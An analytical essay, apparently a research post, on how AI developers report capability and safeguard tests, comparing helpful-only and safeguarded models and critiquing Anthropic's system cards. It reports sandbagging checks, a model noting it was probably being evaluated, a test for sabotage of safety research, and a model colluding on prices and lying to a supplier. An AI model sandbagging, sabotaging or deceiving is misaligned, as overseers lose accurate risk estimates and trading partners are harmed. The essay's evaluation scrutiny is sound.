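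The accuracy scores also need adjusting for guessing. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, Gemini's score of 45% means it could answer about 27% of the questions without guessing, and Claude's 55% means it could answer 40%, while o1 and GPT-4o could answer 60–67%. The gaps between the models are therefore wider after this adjustment than in the raw scores.

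A larger problem is that the researchers could not run a pre-mitigation test, so they used accuracy scores instead. This works only if safeguards did not lower the scores. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* offers some evidence that they did not, since removing safeguards from models with downloadable weights left accuracy about the same. But if Gemini 1.5 Pro declined some of the chemistry questions, for example, its 45% score would understate its chemistry knowledge.

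Even an accurate score on these questions measures a narrow kind of ability, because picking the right answer out of four takes less skill than guiding a person through a synthesis and working out why it failed. The researchers also measured ability and refusal with different questions, and a "compliant" answer could still have been wrong. With a helpful-only model, they could have put the 39 unsafe requests to both that model and the mitigated one, and graded the answers for accuracy as well as compliance. Any difference would then have come from the mitigations, apart from side effects of the helpful-only training.

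The compliance rates probably describe plain requests, since the summary mentions no jailbreaks. Bowen and colleagues want developers to report how well safeguards hold up under attack, but their own experiment does not seem to test this. A determined attacker might have got o1 to comply with far more than 10–15% of requests, which would undermine the case for releasing it even through a controlled interface.

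### What companies disclosed then and later

The paper and its summary also survey company practice. The models covered are now several generations old, so the survey is useful mainly as a record of early 2025. Of these models, o1 had the most complete pre- and post-mitigation results. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for dangerous abilities, but Bowen and colleagues found no clear definition of the term and no post-mitigation results. Google reported only post-mitigation tests for Gemini 1.5.

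The survey found less reporting from companies that let anyone download their models, even though safeguards are easiest to remove from such models. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious actors could do with Llama 3.1 405B, but gave little detail about its tests. Alibaba gave basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

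One entry was already out of date when the summary appeared. It lists OpenAI's Deep Research agent as having no system card yet, but OpenAI had published one in February 2025.

The best record of later practice is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology. The institute's staff compile evidence sheets on each company's flagship model, and outside experts use them to assign grades. The sheets cover elicitation, including whether the company reported using helpful-only models. The table combines the July 2025 sheet with those in the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the *AI Safety Index*.

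| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, in CBRN tests | Yes, in CBRN and AI research tests |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, but not clear in which tests | Yes, including versions given to outside testers |
| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes, in CBRN and social-engineering tests |
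| xAI | No tests reported | None mentioned | Yes, in tests of dual-use abilities |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No tests reported | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not covered | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | None mentioned |

By this measure, disclosure spread from two companies to four in a year. The measure is crude because the Future of Life Institute relies mainly on what companies choose to publish. "None mentioned" may mean that a company did no such test or that it did one and didn't report it. A "yes" can also leave out important details. For GPT-5, the Institute noted that OpenAI used helpful-only variants "where relevant" without specifying which evaluations used them, so a reader can't tell which version produced which score.

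The index also covers whether the company tested the snapshot it released, which the FAR.AI scheme leaves out. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had run their final safety tests on the released version. It found no description of the tests for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, so readers could not tell what the company had tested for.

Meta's report on its Muse Spark model comes close to what Bowen and colleagues asked for. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta tested the standard model, a helpful-only version and the Meta AI product. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without mitigations reached its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats, and that mitigations reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Reporting both results lets readers see that the case for release depends on the safeguards.

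### Whether one configuration can be enough

One objection to the proposal is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. If a helpful-only model, tested with strong elicitation, can't do anything dangerous, then no jailbreak can extract a dangerous ability from it, and testing its refusals takes time and money without affecting the decision. Alternatively, a developer can assume the worst about the model's abilities and show that its safeguards and security are strong enough anyway, in which case it wouldn't need to measure those abilities.

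The first of these arguments fits how companies already work. The Frontier Model Forum says capability assessments check for specified dangerous abilities and inform later decisions. If an assessment finds none of these abilities, the developer may have little reason to study the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues argue that a weak model with untested safeguards gives no assurance that the next, more capable model will be safe. They also argue that if a developer reports only that its safeguards work, outsiders don't know how much harm would follow if they failed. The first point is a good reason to start testing safeguards early, but not to hold back a model that is harmless without them. The second is stronger, because safeguards do fail, and a government deciding how closely the weights should be guarded needs to know what a thief could do with them.

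*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. Many assume that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The weakness of this argument is that it depends on how well the tests can measure ability.

On balance, the objection holds only when a well-elicited helpful-only model scores so far below the level of concern that better elicitation is unlikely to close the gap. A low score from a safeguarded model isn't enough, because it may reflect refusals.

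Fewer leading models now qualify for that exception. The Future of Life Institute records in the 2026 index that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.7 to need protections against biological misuse, and that OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity. Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, it has to show that the safeguards work. Ability tests are still useful to check whether the model has reached the next threshold, where stricter rules apply.

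### The risk of making helpful-only models

Another objection is that the proposal would have companies create models that are especially dangerous if stolen. Thieves could use a helpful-only model for attacks without having to jailbreak or retrain it. If every developer had to make one, some of those developers would have poor security. Giving outside testers access would create more ways for the model to leak or for an insider to misuse it.

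Bowen and colleagues want government AI security institutes to have access to pre-mitigation models, but only under strict security protocols. They would also accept limited public disclosure. At a minimum, a company would state whether the model exceeded a danger threshold set in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. Publishing the raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1, would be better.

The added danger from a helpful-only model depends on the attacker's access. A thief who gets the ordinary weights can easily remove the refusals, so stealing the helpful-only weights would save little work. The model adds more danger when an attacker can send it requests but can't retrain it, as with a dishonest employee or an outsider with a tester's stolen password. Developers can reduce that risk by limiting accounts, logging their use and shutting the model down after the tests.

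Several companies have told the Institute that they already provide this kind of access. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai each gave at least one outside tester a "helpful-only" or base model. The testers used the models through an API, which does not require sharing the weights. Google DeepMind gave testers Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters disabled. This version is safer to share but keeps its refusal training, so refusals may have lowered the scores.

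These answers are hard to interpret because the survey puts "helpful-only" and base models in a single category. Base models follow instructions poorly, so a tester who got one might underestimate what the finished model could do. Outsiders also can't easily check the claims. xAI did not name its testers, and Z.ai described its outside testing as covering "general safety issues".

Security measures can lower a score. Meta ran its sensitive chemical and biological tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and the Future of Life Institute notes that the results are therefore a lower-bound estimate. It seems reasonable to accept this limitation to keep such a model contained, provided the company states it next to the score.

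### Harm that nobody asked for

The FAR.AI scheme is about misuse. It measures what a model could do for a malicious person and how often it agrees to help (its compliance rate). A model might refuse every request for a chemical weapon and still sabotage its developer's research unprompted, which the compliance rate would not show.

Misaligned behavior could even distort the ability score. If a model deliberately underperforms on the chemistry questions and refuses the unsafe requests, the scheme groups it with models for which broad access may be safe. The developer would need separate tests for sandbagging to catch the mistake.

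The ability results have some value here, because a model that can't break into a computer network when told to can't do it on its own initiative either. Testers also need to watch what the model does when it has the opportunity to cause harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers place a model in a simulated AI company as a research assistant and look for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also examine whether the model can tell the simulation from real use.

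A helpful-only version is usually the wrong choice for this kind of test because its training has side effects. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of another Claude model. "Pre-release" describes only when the developer saved the snapshot, so a pre-release model is not necessarily "pre-mitigation" and may already have had all its refusal training.

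## Anthropic's helpful-only models in biological and influence-campaign tests

Anthropic now describes the model versions it tests much more fully than it did for Claude 3, when it reported results from a "low-refusal" model without defining the term. Its card for Claude Opus 4.6 names three kinds of snapshot: helpful-only, safety-trained and release candidate. The first two labels describe how the model handles harmful requests, while the third indicates how close the snapshot is to the model that Anthropic ships.

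Anthropic's descriptions of "helpful-only" models vary. In the introduction to the Claude Opus 5 card (July 2026), Anthropic says the helpful-only version has no safeguards, but later in the card it says this version has "reduced harmlessness training". In the Claude Mythos 5 card (June 2026), it says helpful-only variants have had their safeguards "trained away". Reducing or reversing refusal training can leave some reluctance behind, and Anthropic found traces of it in the helpful-only Mythos 5.

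### Pooled results and highest scores

Anthropic ran its automated biological tests of Opus 5 on several snapshots, including a helpful-only one, and published only the highest score on each test to estimate the most the model could do. This works well for checking whether any tested version reached a level of concern. It also protects against a faulty helpful-only model, because if a safeguarded version scores higher, as sometimes happened with OpenAI's o1, Anthropic publishes that score instead.

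However, the reader cannot tell which version produced which score. For example, Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions with images. If the released model got that score, refusal training does not stop it from answering such questions. If the helpful-only version did, the released model might answer far fewer.

The highest of several scores also tends to be too high. Suppose three snapshots have the same true score of 0.55, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.02 (one standard deviation). On average, the best of the three will score about 0.567. Overestimating by that much is reasonable for caution, but it distorts comparisons with a model that has only one score. Opus 5's 0.59 appears beside Mythos 5's 0.56, which came from a single helpful-only version. By September, Anthropic had updated the software for this test and the order had reversed. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and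 Opus 5 scored 0.55.

An average across versions would be even harder to interpret. In the invented example from the first section, the helpful-only model completed 60 tasks and the refusal-trained model completed 12, so their average of 36 would not reflect how either model performed.

Anthropic also relied partly on an early snapshot when it judged Opus 5 less capable than Mythos 5 in biology. Opus 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5, or slightly better, on the automated biological tests. But in a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours to run a protein-design project, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and nothing in the other.

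This reverses the logic of publishing the highest score. When a developer argues that a model is less capable than another, the cautious choice is to test that model's strongest version, and the final Opus 5 might have done better than the early snapshot. The judgment also affected safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological protection as the older Opus 4.8, but it had added new restrictions on advanced biology to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

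### Which version took which biological test

The Mythos 5 card describes the versions used more clearly. Anthropic applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, but says the CB-2 judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

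| Test | Version | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by experts | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Very useful for research and planning, but weak at new ideas and too optimistic |
| Uplift trials, in which people attempt a planning task with the model's help | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Biology teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | 0.77 and 0.91 on two long tasks, where 0.80 counts as notable; 0.56 on virology images, where experts average 0.22 |
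| Automated tests on skills relevant to new weapons | Final Mythos 5 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people on a sequence design and prediction task |
| Tabletop exercise on protecting a crop from disease | Final Mythos 5 | Two of three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams with specialists |

Anthropic chose which version of the model to test based on whether refusals would lower the score. A safety-trained model would probably refuse to help a red teamer plan an attack. But there is no reason for it to refuse to help protect a rice crop, so Anthropic could use the model it was about to release in that exercise.

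The rule is sensible, but it means that no biological test has a score for both versions. In a footnote, Anthropic states that it did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, and that it expects their "risk-relevant capabilities to have been broadly similar". The helpful-only version is earlier and has also been through helpful-only training. Either difference could have lowered its scores, and the card does not measure by how much.

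Anthropic could have checked part of its claim that the two versions are similar with little extra work. The automated tests on skills relevant to new weapons draw few refusals, so Anthropic could have run them on both versions. It already ran each model eight times on these tests, and eight more runs with the helpful-only snapshot would have shown whether it was noticeably worse at biology than the final model. Those runs would not have measured how much the snapshot helps a person over several days, but they would have provided some evidence for the claim.

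Anthropic is also slightly unclear about which model version each human-run test used. In the methods section, it says the tabletop exercise used the final model. In the results, it groups the exercise with the red teaming and uplift trials and says participants "generally" used the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The exercise is presumably the exception, but Anthropic could have made this clear by naming the version beside each result.

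### What the choice of version means for the two thresholds

An understated score would change little for CB-1, because Anthropic already applies the protections that go with that threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the decision on the later Mythos 5.1, says that because Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help with known weapons, its assessment concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts.

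The choice of version matters more for CB-2. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached this threshold came from the tabletop exercise, which used the final model. Given 16 hours, the teams produced work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. The main evidence against this was that the model produced few new ideas and had poor strategic judgment, such as carrying out plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic drew these conclusions from the red teaming, the uplift trials and the tabletop exercise, the first two of which used the helpful-only snapshot.

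Some of the weaknesses may therefore come partly from using a helpful-only version for the tests. In the card for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports similar problems, such as overconfident plans and a lack of new ideas. It says they also occur in other versions but "may be more pronounced in the helpful-only model variant" that its red teamers used. If that was also true in June, Anthropic treated a side effect of helpful-only training as a reason to think Mythos 5 was less dangerous. The final model also showed weaknesses in the tabletop exercise, which limits how much this could matter.

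### Checking whether the helpful-only model held back

Anthropic did check whether refusals or sandbagging had affected its dangerous-capability evaluations. It sampled 2,440 transcripts from three groups of tests.

| Subject of the tests | Version | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Helpful-only Mythos 5 | 1,700 |
| Cyberattacks | Mythos 5 | 500 |
| AI research and development | Mythos 5 | 240 |

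An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for sandbagging, meaning signs that the tested model had refused, given deliberately wrong answers, made little effort or considered doing any of these. It gave a second score for anything strange or concerning. A researcher then read the nine transcripts that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for concern.

In two of the nine cases, the helpful-only model was working on a task about screening DNA orders and wrote in its reasoning that it did not intend to pursue one of the task's harmful aims as hard as it could. In six others, it considered refusing but decided to make a full effort. In the ninth, which was unrelated to harmful requests, it decided not to use a trick that would have made a program look faster than it was.

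Eight cases in 1,700 is about 0.5%, which is low, but the method mostly finds hesitation that the model states. If a model did worse work without saying so, the grader could easily mistake this for a lack of ability, and Anthropic does not estimate how many such cases the grader would miss.

The sample also leaves out the red-teaming and uplift conversations, where the helpful-only model's performance mattered most. Anthropic notes that none of the evaluations in the sample was critical to its decisions about the thresholds.

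Anthropic also published an excerpt in which the helpful-only model recognized that it was probably in an evaluation and used this as one reason to help. A model that helps because it thinks the request is only a test might help less in a more realistic exercise, and its score there would understate what it could do.

### How far Anthropic's reasons go

Anthropic concludes that the hesitation probably had no significant effect on its biological findings, and gives three reasons.

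It first argues that the model's doubts did not lead to refusals or to clearly worse work. Even in the two cases where the model meant to hold back, the aim it neglected conflicts with another part of the task, and models often make the same compromise just to finish it. The detailed scores partly support this. All the models received full marks on the criteria that included screening, but they differed on whether their designs would function. Mythos 5 produced a workable design for only 2 of 10 targets, compared with 7 for Opus 5, whose figure is the best of several snapshots. Mythos 5's low total therefore came mainly from parts of the task other than the one it was reluctant to pursue. Reluctance could still have reduced its effort on the whole task, and only a comparison with a more willing version could test that.

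Anthropic also argues that the helpful-only model readily points out the limits of its work, so an expert would notice any hesitation and could overcome it. This is convincing for red teaming, where a person can ask again or rephrase the request, but less so for automated tests, where a grading program deducts points for a missing step even if the model discloses the omission.

Finally, Anthropic points out that several of the most important tests involved harmless tasks, which give a model no reason to hold back. This applies to the tabletop exercise and the automated tests of skills relevant to new weapons, but not to the expert red teaming or the uplift trials, which also informed the CB-2 decision.

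Together, these reasons make it likely that hesitation barely affected the automated scores on known weapons, which were not critical to Anthropic's threshold decisions. The reasons are less reassuring about the red teaming and the uplift trials, and they do not address abilities that the helpful-only version may have lacked because it was an earlier snapshot or because its extra training had damaged them.

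Anthropic repeated the check for Mythos 5.1 on 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version and 300 from ordinary Mythos 5.1. None scored above 1 for sandbagging. One helpful-only transcript ended in gibberish, which did not seem deliberate. The lack of higher scores is only weak evidence of improvement, because if the rate were still 8 in 1,700, a sample of 500 would contain no such case about 9% of the time ((1 − 8/1,700)^500 ≈ 0.09).

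Anthropic's wording elsewhere in the Mythos 5.1 card is also less reassuring than the check. Anthropic says the helpful-only model occasionally refuses or underperforms on a small fraction of biology tasks. For Mythos 5, it had said only that the helpful-only model tended to "consider" doing so. Anthropic doesn't report how many times either model refused, although that is the simplest measure of how helpful a helpful-only model is.

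### An audit of the helpful-only version's character

Helpful-only training can also change a model's character, so Anthropic ran a behavioral audit on the helpful-only Mythos 5 it had used for red teaming, the biological uplift trial and the automated tests on known weapons. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 acted as the investigator, inventing situations, talking to the model under test and scoring its conduct. It ran about 1,450 investigations of each version of Mythos 5, and many investigations included several conversations.

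The audit covered signs of misalignment, such as harmful actions nobody asked for. Anthropic left out scores for cooperation with misuse because a helpful-only model is supposed to do badly on them.

The helpful-only version behaved much like the ordinary one and still very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions matched its stated views. It often recognized that an AI should not help with a harmful request, then helped anyway. Anthropic's training seems to have changed what the model did more than what it considered right. This fits the six transcripts in which the model considered refusing and then proceeded with the task.

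The result makes it less likely that hidden goals distorted the helpful-only Mythos 5's scores. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic used a light version of the audit that gave the model no interactive computer environment and the investigator only 50 actions. The audit also compared the two versions' behavior, not their skill in biology, so the footnote's assumption of similar ability remains untested.

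### Influence campaigns: ability and refusal reported separately

Anthropic's tests of online influence campaigns separate ability from refusal more clearly. The model has to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. There are two scenarios, in which it tries either to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate or to inflame divisions between groups in a country. The platforms can ban its accounts and limit how often it posts.

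Anthropic gives this task to a helpful-only version of the model to measure ability. It runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reports the median score at the hardest level. It separately states how the fully trained model responds. The table combines the scores from the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards.

| Model | Voter suppression, helpful-only (out of 32) | Polarization, helpful-only (out of 32) | Fully trained version |
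|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | Refused |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | Refused |

A reader who saw only the last column would miss the jump in ability with Mythos 5.1. Because of that jump, Anthropic's case for release depends more on refusals and other safeguards.

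The scores also affect how Anthropic classifies the models. A model meets Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction. In September, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the highest the test can measure and Claude simulated the campaign's targets.

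The second reason supports the cautious verdict, since a campaign that persuades simulated users may not persuade people. The first reason, that the model scored near the top of the scale, does not suggest that it is less capable than it looks, because a model with such a score could be just past the threshold or far beyond it. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and continuing to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime.

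There is much less evidence about refusal than about ability. Anthropic does not report how many times it gave the campaign tasks to the fully trained models, or whether anyone tried to disguise the request. A real operator could ask for one piece of a campaign at a time. Another Anthropic test comes closer to this by using simulated users who gradually push for more help with election-related abuses. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of these conversations and Mythos 5.1 in 90%. In one case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 repeatedly refused to make a list of fake supporters but described how to construct one as it refused. "Refused" in the table therefore refers to the response to an undisguised request for a whole campaign.

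Two helpful-only scores may also not be comparable if the test changed between them. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic used an older version of the influence-campaign test. The helpful-only Opus 4.8 met 73.3% of the criteria in the voter-suppression scenario, and the helpful-only Mythos 5 met 67.1%. Anthropic changed the task and the scoring for the Opus 5 card, and the helpful-only Mythos 5 then scored higher than the helpful-only Opus 4.8, by 24 points to 21.

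The Mythos 5.1 card also has a labeling problem here. Anthropic states at the start of the chapter containing the campaign test that all the chapter's evaluations used the final snapshot, but the campaign scores come from a helpful-only variant. Both can be true only if Anthropic made the variant from the final snapshot, which it does not specify.

### Comparing one card with the next

A change of version can complicate a comparison between models, as it did in the tabletop exercise. With Mythos 5, the teams of general biologists did better overall than the teams with specialists, which suggested that the model could make up for missing expertise. With Mythos 5.1, the teams with specialists did slightly better. A reader might conclude that the newer model helps non-specialists less.

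But the two exercises may have used different kinds of model. Participants in the Mythos 5 exercise used the final version. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic does not name the version used, but writes that participants in its human-run tests generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The exercise was small, with six teams in the first round and five in the second, so chance could also explain the change.

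Summaries of the results can easily omit such details. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, describes the consensus in biology as "Mythos 5.1 is similar to Mythos 5". The experts who rated Mythos 5.1 had generally used the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on Anthropic's judgment that this snapshot was representative of the final model.

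The newest release continues the same tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products again share one underlying model, and Fable has the stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the new card by section number. Biological threats and influence campaigns are in the same places as in the Mythos 5.1 card, so their results are easy to find in both.

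## Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5: the same weights without and with added safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model under two names, with identical weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners who defend widely used software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Fable 5 has added classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

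The separate names help distinguish scores for the model (Mythos 5) from scores for the product (Fable 5), but they are not enough to label a result, because a Fable 5 score can come largely from Opus 4.8 and both names cover more than one set of safeguards. The same system card also includes a third configuration, the helpful-only version discussed in the previous section.

### How Anthropic chooses which version to test

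In the card's introduction, Anthropic says that, depending on context, it tests either Mythos 5 "without safeguards", to measure the model's own abilities, or Fable 5 with its safeguards on, as the public uses it. It says it notes its choice clearly throughout. "Context" is a vague criterion, but in practice Anthropic uses Mythos 5 to find out what the weights can do and how the model behaves, and adds Fable 5 mainly to show what users get.

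The phrase "without safeguards" fits the tests of Mythos 5 better than the product, which has its safeguards lifted only "in some areas", according to Anthropic's launch announcement. The partners who defend software get the model without the cyber safeguards. Selected biologists were to get it without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. Anthropic calls the biologists' version Fable 5 in one paragraph of the announcement and Mythos 5 in another.

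Fable 5 also handles flagged requests differently depending on where people use it. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request falls back to Opus 4.8 and the user sees a notice. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although developers can switch on fallback. Some other interfaces always fall back. On a risky task, one "Fable 5" user could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 while another gets no answer.

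### The labels Anthropic corrected

On June 11, two days after the release, Anthropic corrected figures in the FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench parts of the card's chapter on general capabilities. The figures had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The first two tests cover programming, and AutomationBench covers professional tasks.

A reader of the original card would have thought these scores came from the model without the added safeguards. That matters if the classifiers triggered, because Opus 4.8 then answered part of the test and the score probably understates what the weights can do. This could happen even on harmless programming tasks, since Fable 5's classifiers sometimes mistake ordinary coding for hacking. If the classifiers never triggered, the two versions should score the same apart from chance.

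A short note can remove doubt about which model produced a result. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, reported its results under the name Fable 5. Anthropic adds in a footnote that no part of the test triggered a fallback, so all the results describe the underlying model. Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. Without the footnote, a reader could wonder whether some of this behavior came from a fallback to Opus 4.8.

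The June 11 revision also recorded that Anthropic had changed the safeguard against frontier AI development to send requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards already did.

### Cyber scores without a Fable row

All the cyber capability scores in the card come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off. Anthropic argues that the underlying model's ability matters most for its risk assessment, and says that partners with cyber access get the model in this form.

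| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: average number of steps reached, out of 16 | 10.75 | 9.90 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

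Mythos Preview is an earlier model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The 10.75 comes from runs where the test software prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Without that prompt, Mythos 5 averaged 10.44.

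Fable 5 has no row because, as with Fable 5.1, Anthropic infers from the consistent flags that it would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

The best evidence for this inference is that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench episodes. Even if the model had completed all 16 steps in each of the other three, the overall mean would exceed Opus 4.8's 5.56 by only 3 × (16 − 5.56) / 410, or about 0.08.

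The timing of the flags is a bigger weakness. They came after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300, so the stronger model would have worked on each problem for a while before Opus 4.8 took over. It might reproduce the crash or find a promising line of attack, and Opus 4.8 could then build on that work. Some flags may also have come much later than average, since with a mean of 27, up to about a quarter of the episodes could have run for 100 turns or more before the classifiers flagged them.

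Apparently nobody measured what happens after such a handover. Mythos 5 attempted each of the 41 flaws five times in each of two modes, for a total of 410 episodes. The matching number suggests that Anthropic ran the classifiers on Mythos 5's own episodes and did not let Opus 4.8 finish them.

Two other results make the inference more plausible. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program but rarely turned it into a working exploit, and a good start from a stronger model would not help much with that last step. Anthropic's launch announcement also reports cyber tests of Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of passing them on. Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in that mode, which suggests that the turns before a flag achieve little. But ExploitBench gives some credit just for reaching the faulty code, so 27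 turns could be enough to score something there.

"About the same as Opus 4.8" is a reasonable estimate of Fable 5's average, which could have been measured by running the tests on Fable 5 with fallback on.

These results also mean one set of weights can have three very different ExploitBench scores: 10.75 with safeguards off, probably near 5.56 in an app that falls back to Opus 4.8, and probably close to zero through the API with default settings. Only the 10.75 is a published score for this model.

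Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more uplift than Opus 4.8 does, which is also a limited standard. Meeting it requires a large reduction from what the weights can do in writing Firefox exploits, but only a reduction from 83.8% to 78.1% in reproducing known flaws.

News coverage can blur this distinction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic says the public model "exceeds the capabilities of all its prior releases". Anthropic had compared it only with models that it had made generally available. In hacking, the public product performs about as well as Opus 4.8 and well below Mythos Preview, so the broader claim fits the weights much better than the product. The Axios story does mention the cyber and biology safeguards.

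### Comparing with other companies' models

Anthropic warns that its ExploitBench results "may not be directly comparable" to public leaderboards that test models as their vendors deploy them. Those leaderboards count a refusal or a block as a failure. Anthropic also ran the model with the benchmark's standard software, while other companies may use software built for their own models.

The warning applies to Anthropic's own table too. GPT-5.5 averages 4.44 there, less than half of Mythos 5's score. Anthropic says it obtained the results with all safeguards off, but it doesn't explain how this applies to a model that another company controls. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of the attempts, the gap in ability is smaller than the scores suggest.

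A leaderboard that tested Fable 5 through the API with default settings could also mislead in the other direction. Blocked requests could put Fable 5 below GPT-5.5, although its weights score more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 when requests aren't blocked.

The UK AI Security Institute independently tested the hacking ability of early checkpoints of Mythos 5. It placed them in simulated computer networks, gave them a starting point inside each network and asked them to reach a set goal.

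| Simulated network | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", a weakly defended company network | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Similar result |
| "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defenses | Reached step 21 of 23 at best | Slightly more steps on average |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | Not solved | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |

The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has gained access. It cautioned that the networks had no active defenders. The final model might have done better or worse than the early checkpoints.

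The institute calls Mythos 5 more proficient at such attacks than "any other publicly available model", which could make readers think that the public can use Mythos 5. Anthropic put the product name in brackets wherever it appears in the institute's text, which suggests that the institute wrote about the model under another name. The public got the same weights in Fable 5, with classifiers added. The institute's network tests don't measure how far those classifiers would have let the attacks go.

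### Harmful requests: which layer makes the difference

Anthropic reports results for both versions on ordinary harmful requests. It sent prompts in seven languages and 16 policy areas, such as violence and illegal drugs, and counted how often the answer did not help with the harm. Fable 5's classifiers and fallback were active during testing. The table also covers the refusal of sensitive but harmless requests and the handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

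| Configuration | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Appropriate handling of long self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API, no system prompt | 97.09% | 0.03% | 54% |
| Fable 5, API, no system prompt | 96.94% | 0.01% | 58% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai website | 98.51% | 0.49% | 96% |
| Opus 4.8, API, no system prompt | 97.46% | 0.35% | 61% |
| Opus 4.8, claude.ai website | 98.79% | 0.49% | 85% |

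The added classifiers made no visible difference. Fable 5 scored 0.15 points below Mythos 5 through the API, which is within the margin of error of about 0.2 points on each score. This is expected because the classifiers cover a few technical subjects, while most of the test covers other kinds of harm. When a classifier triggers, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which handles harmful requests about as well.

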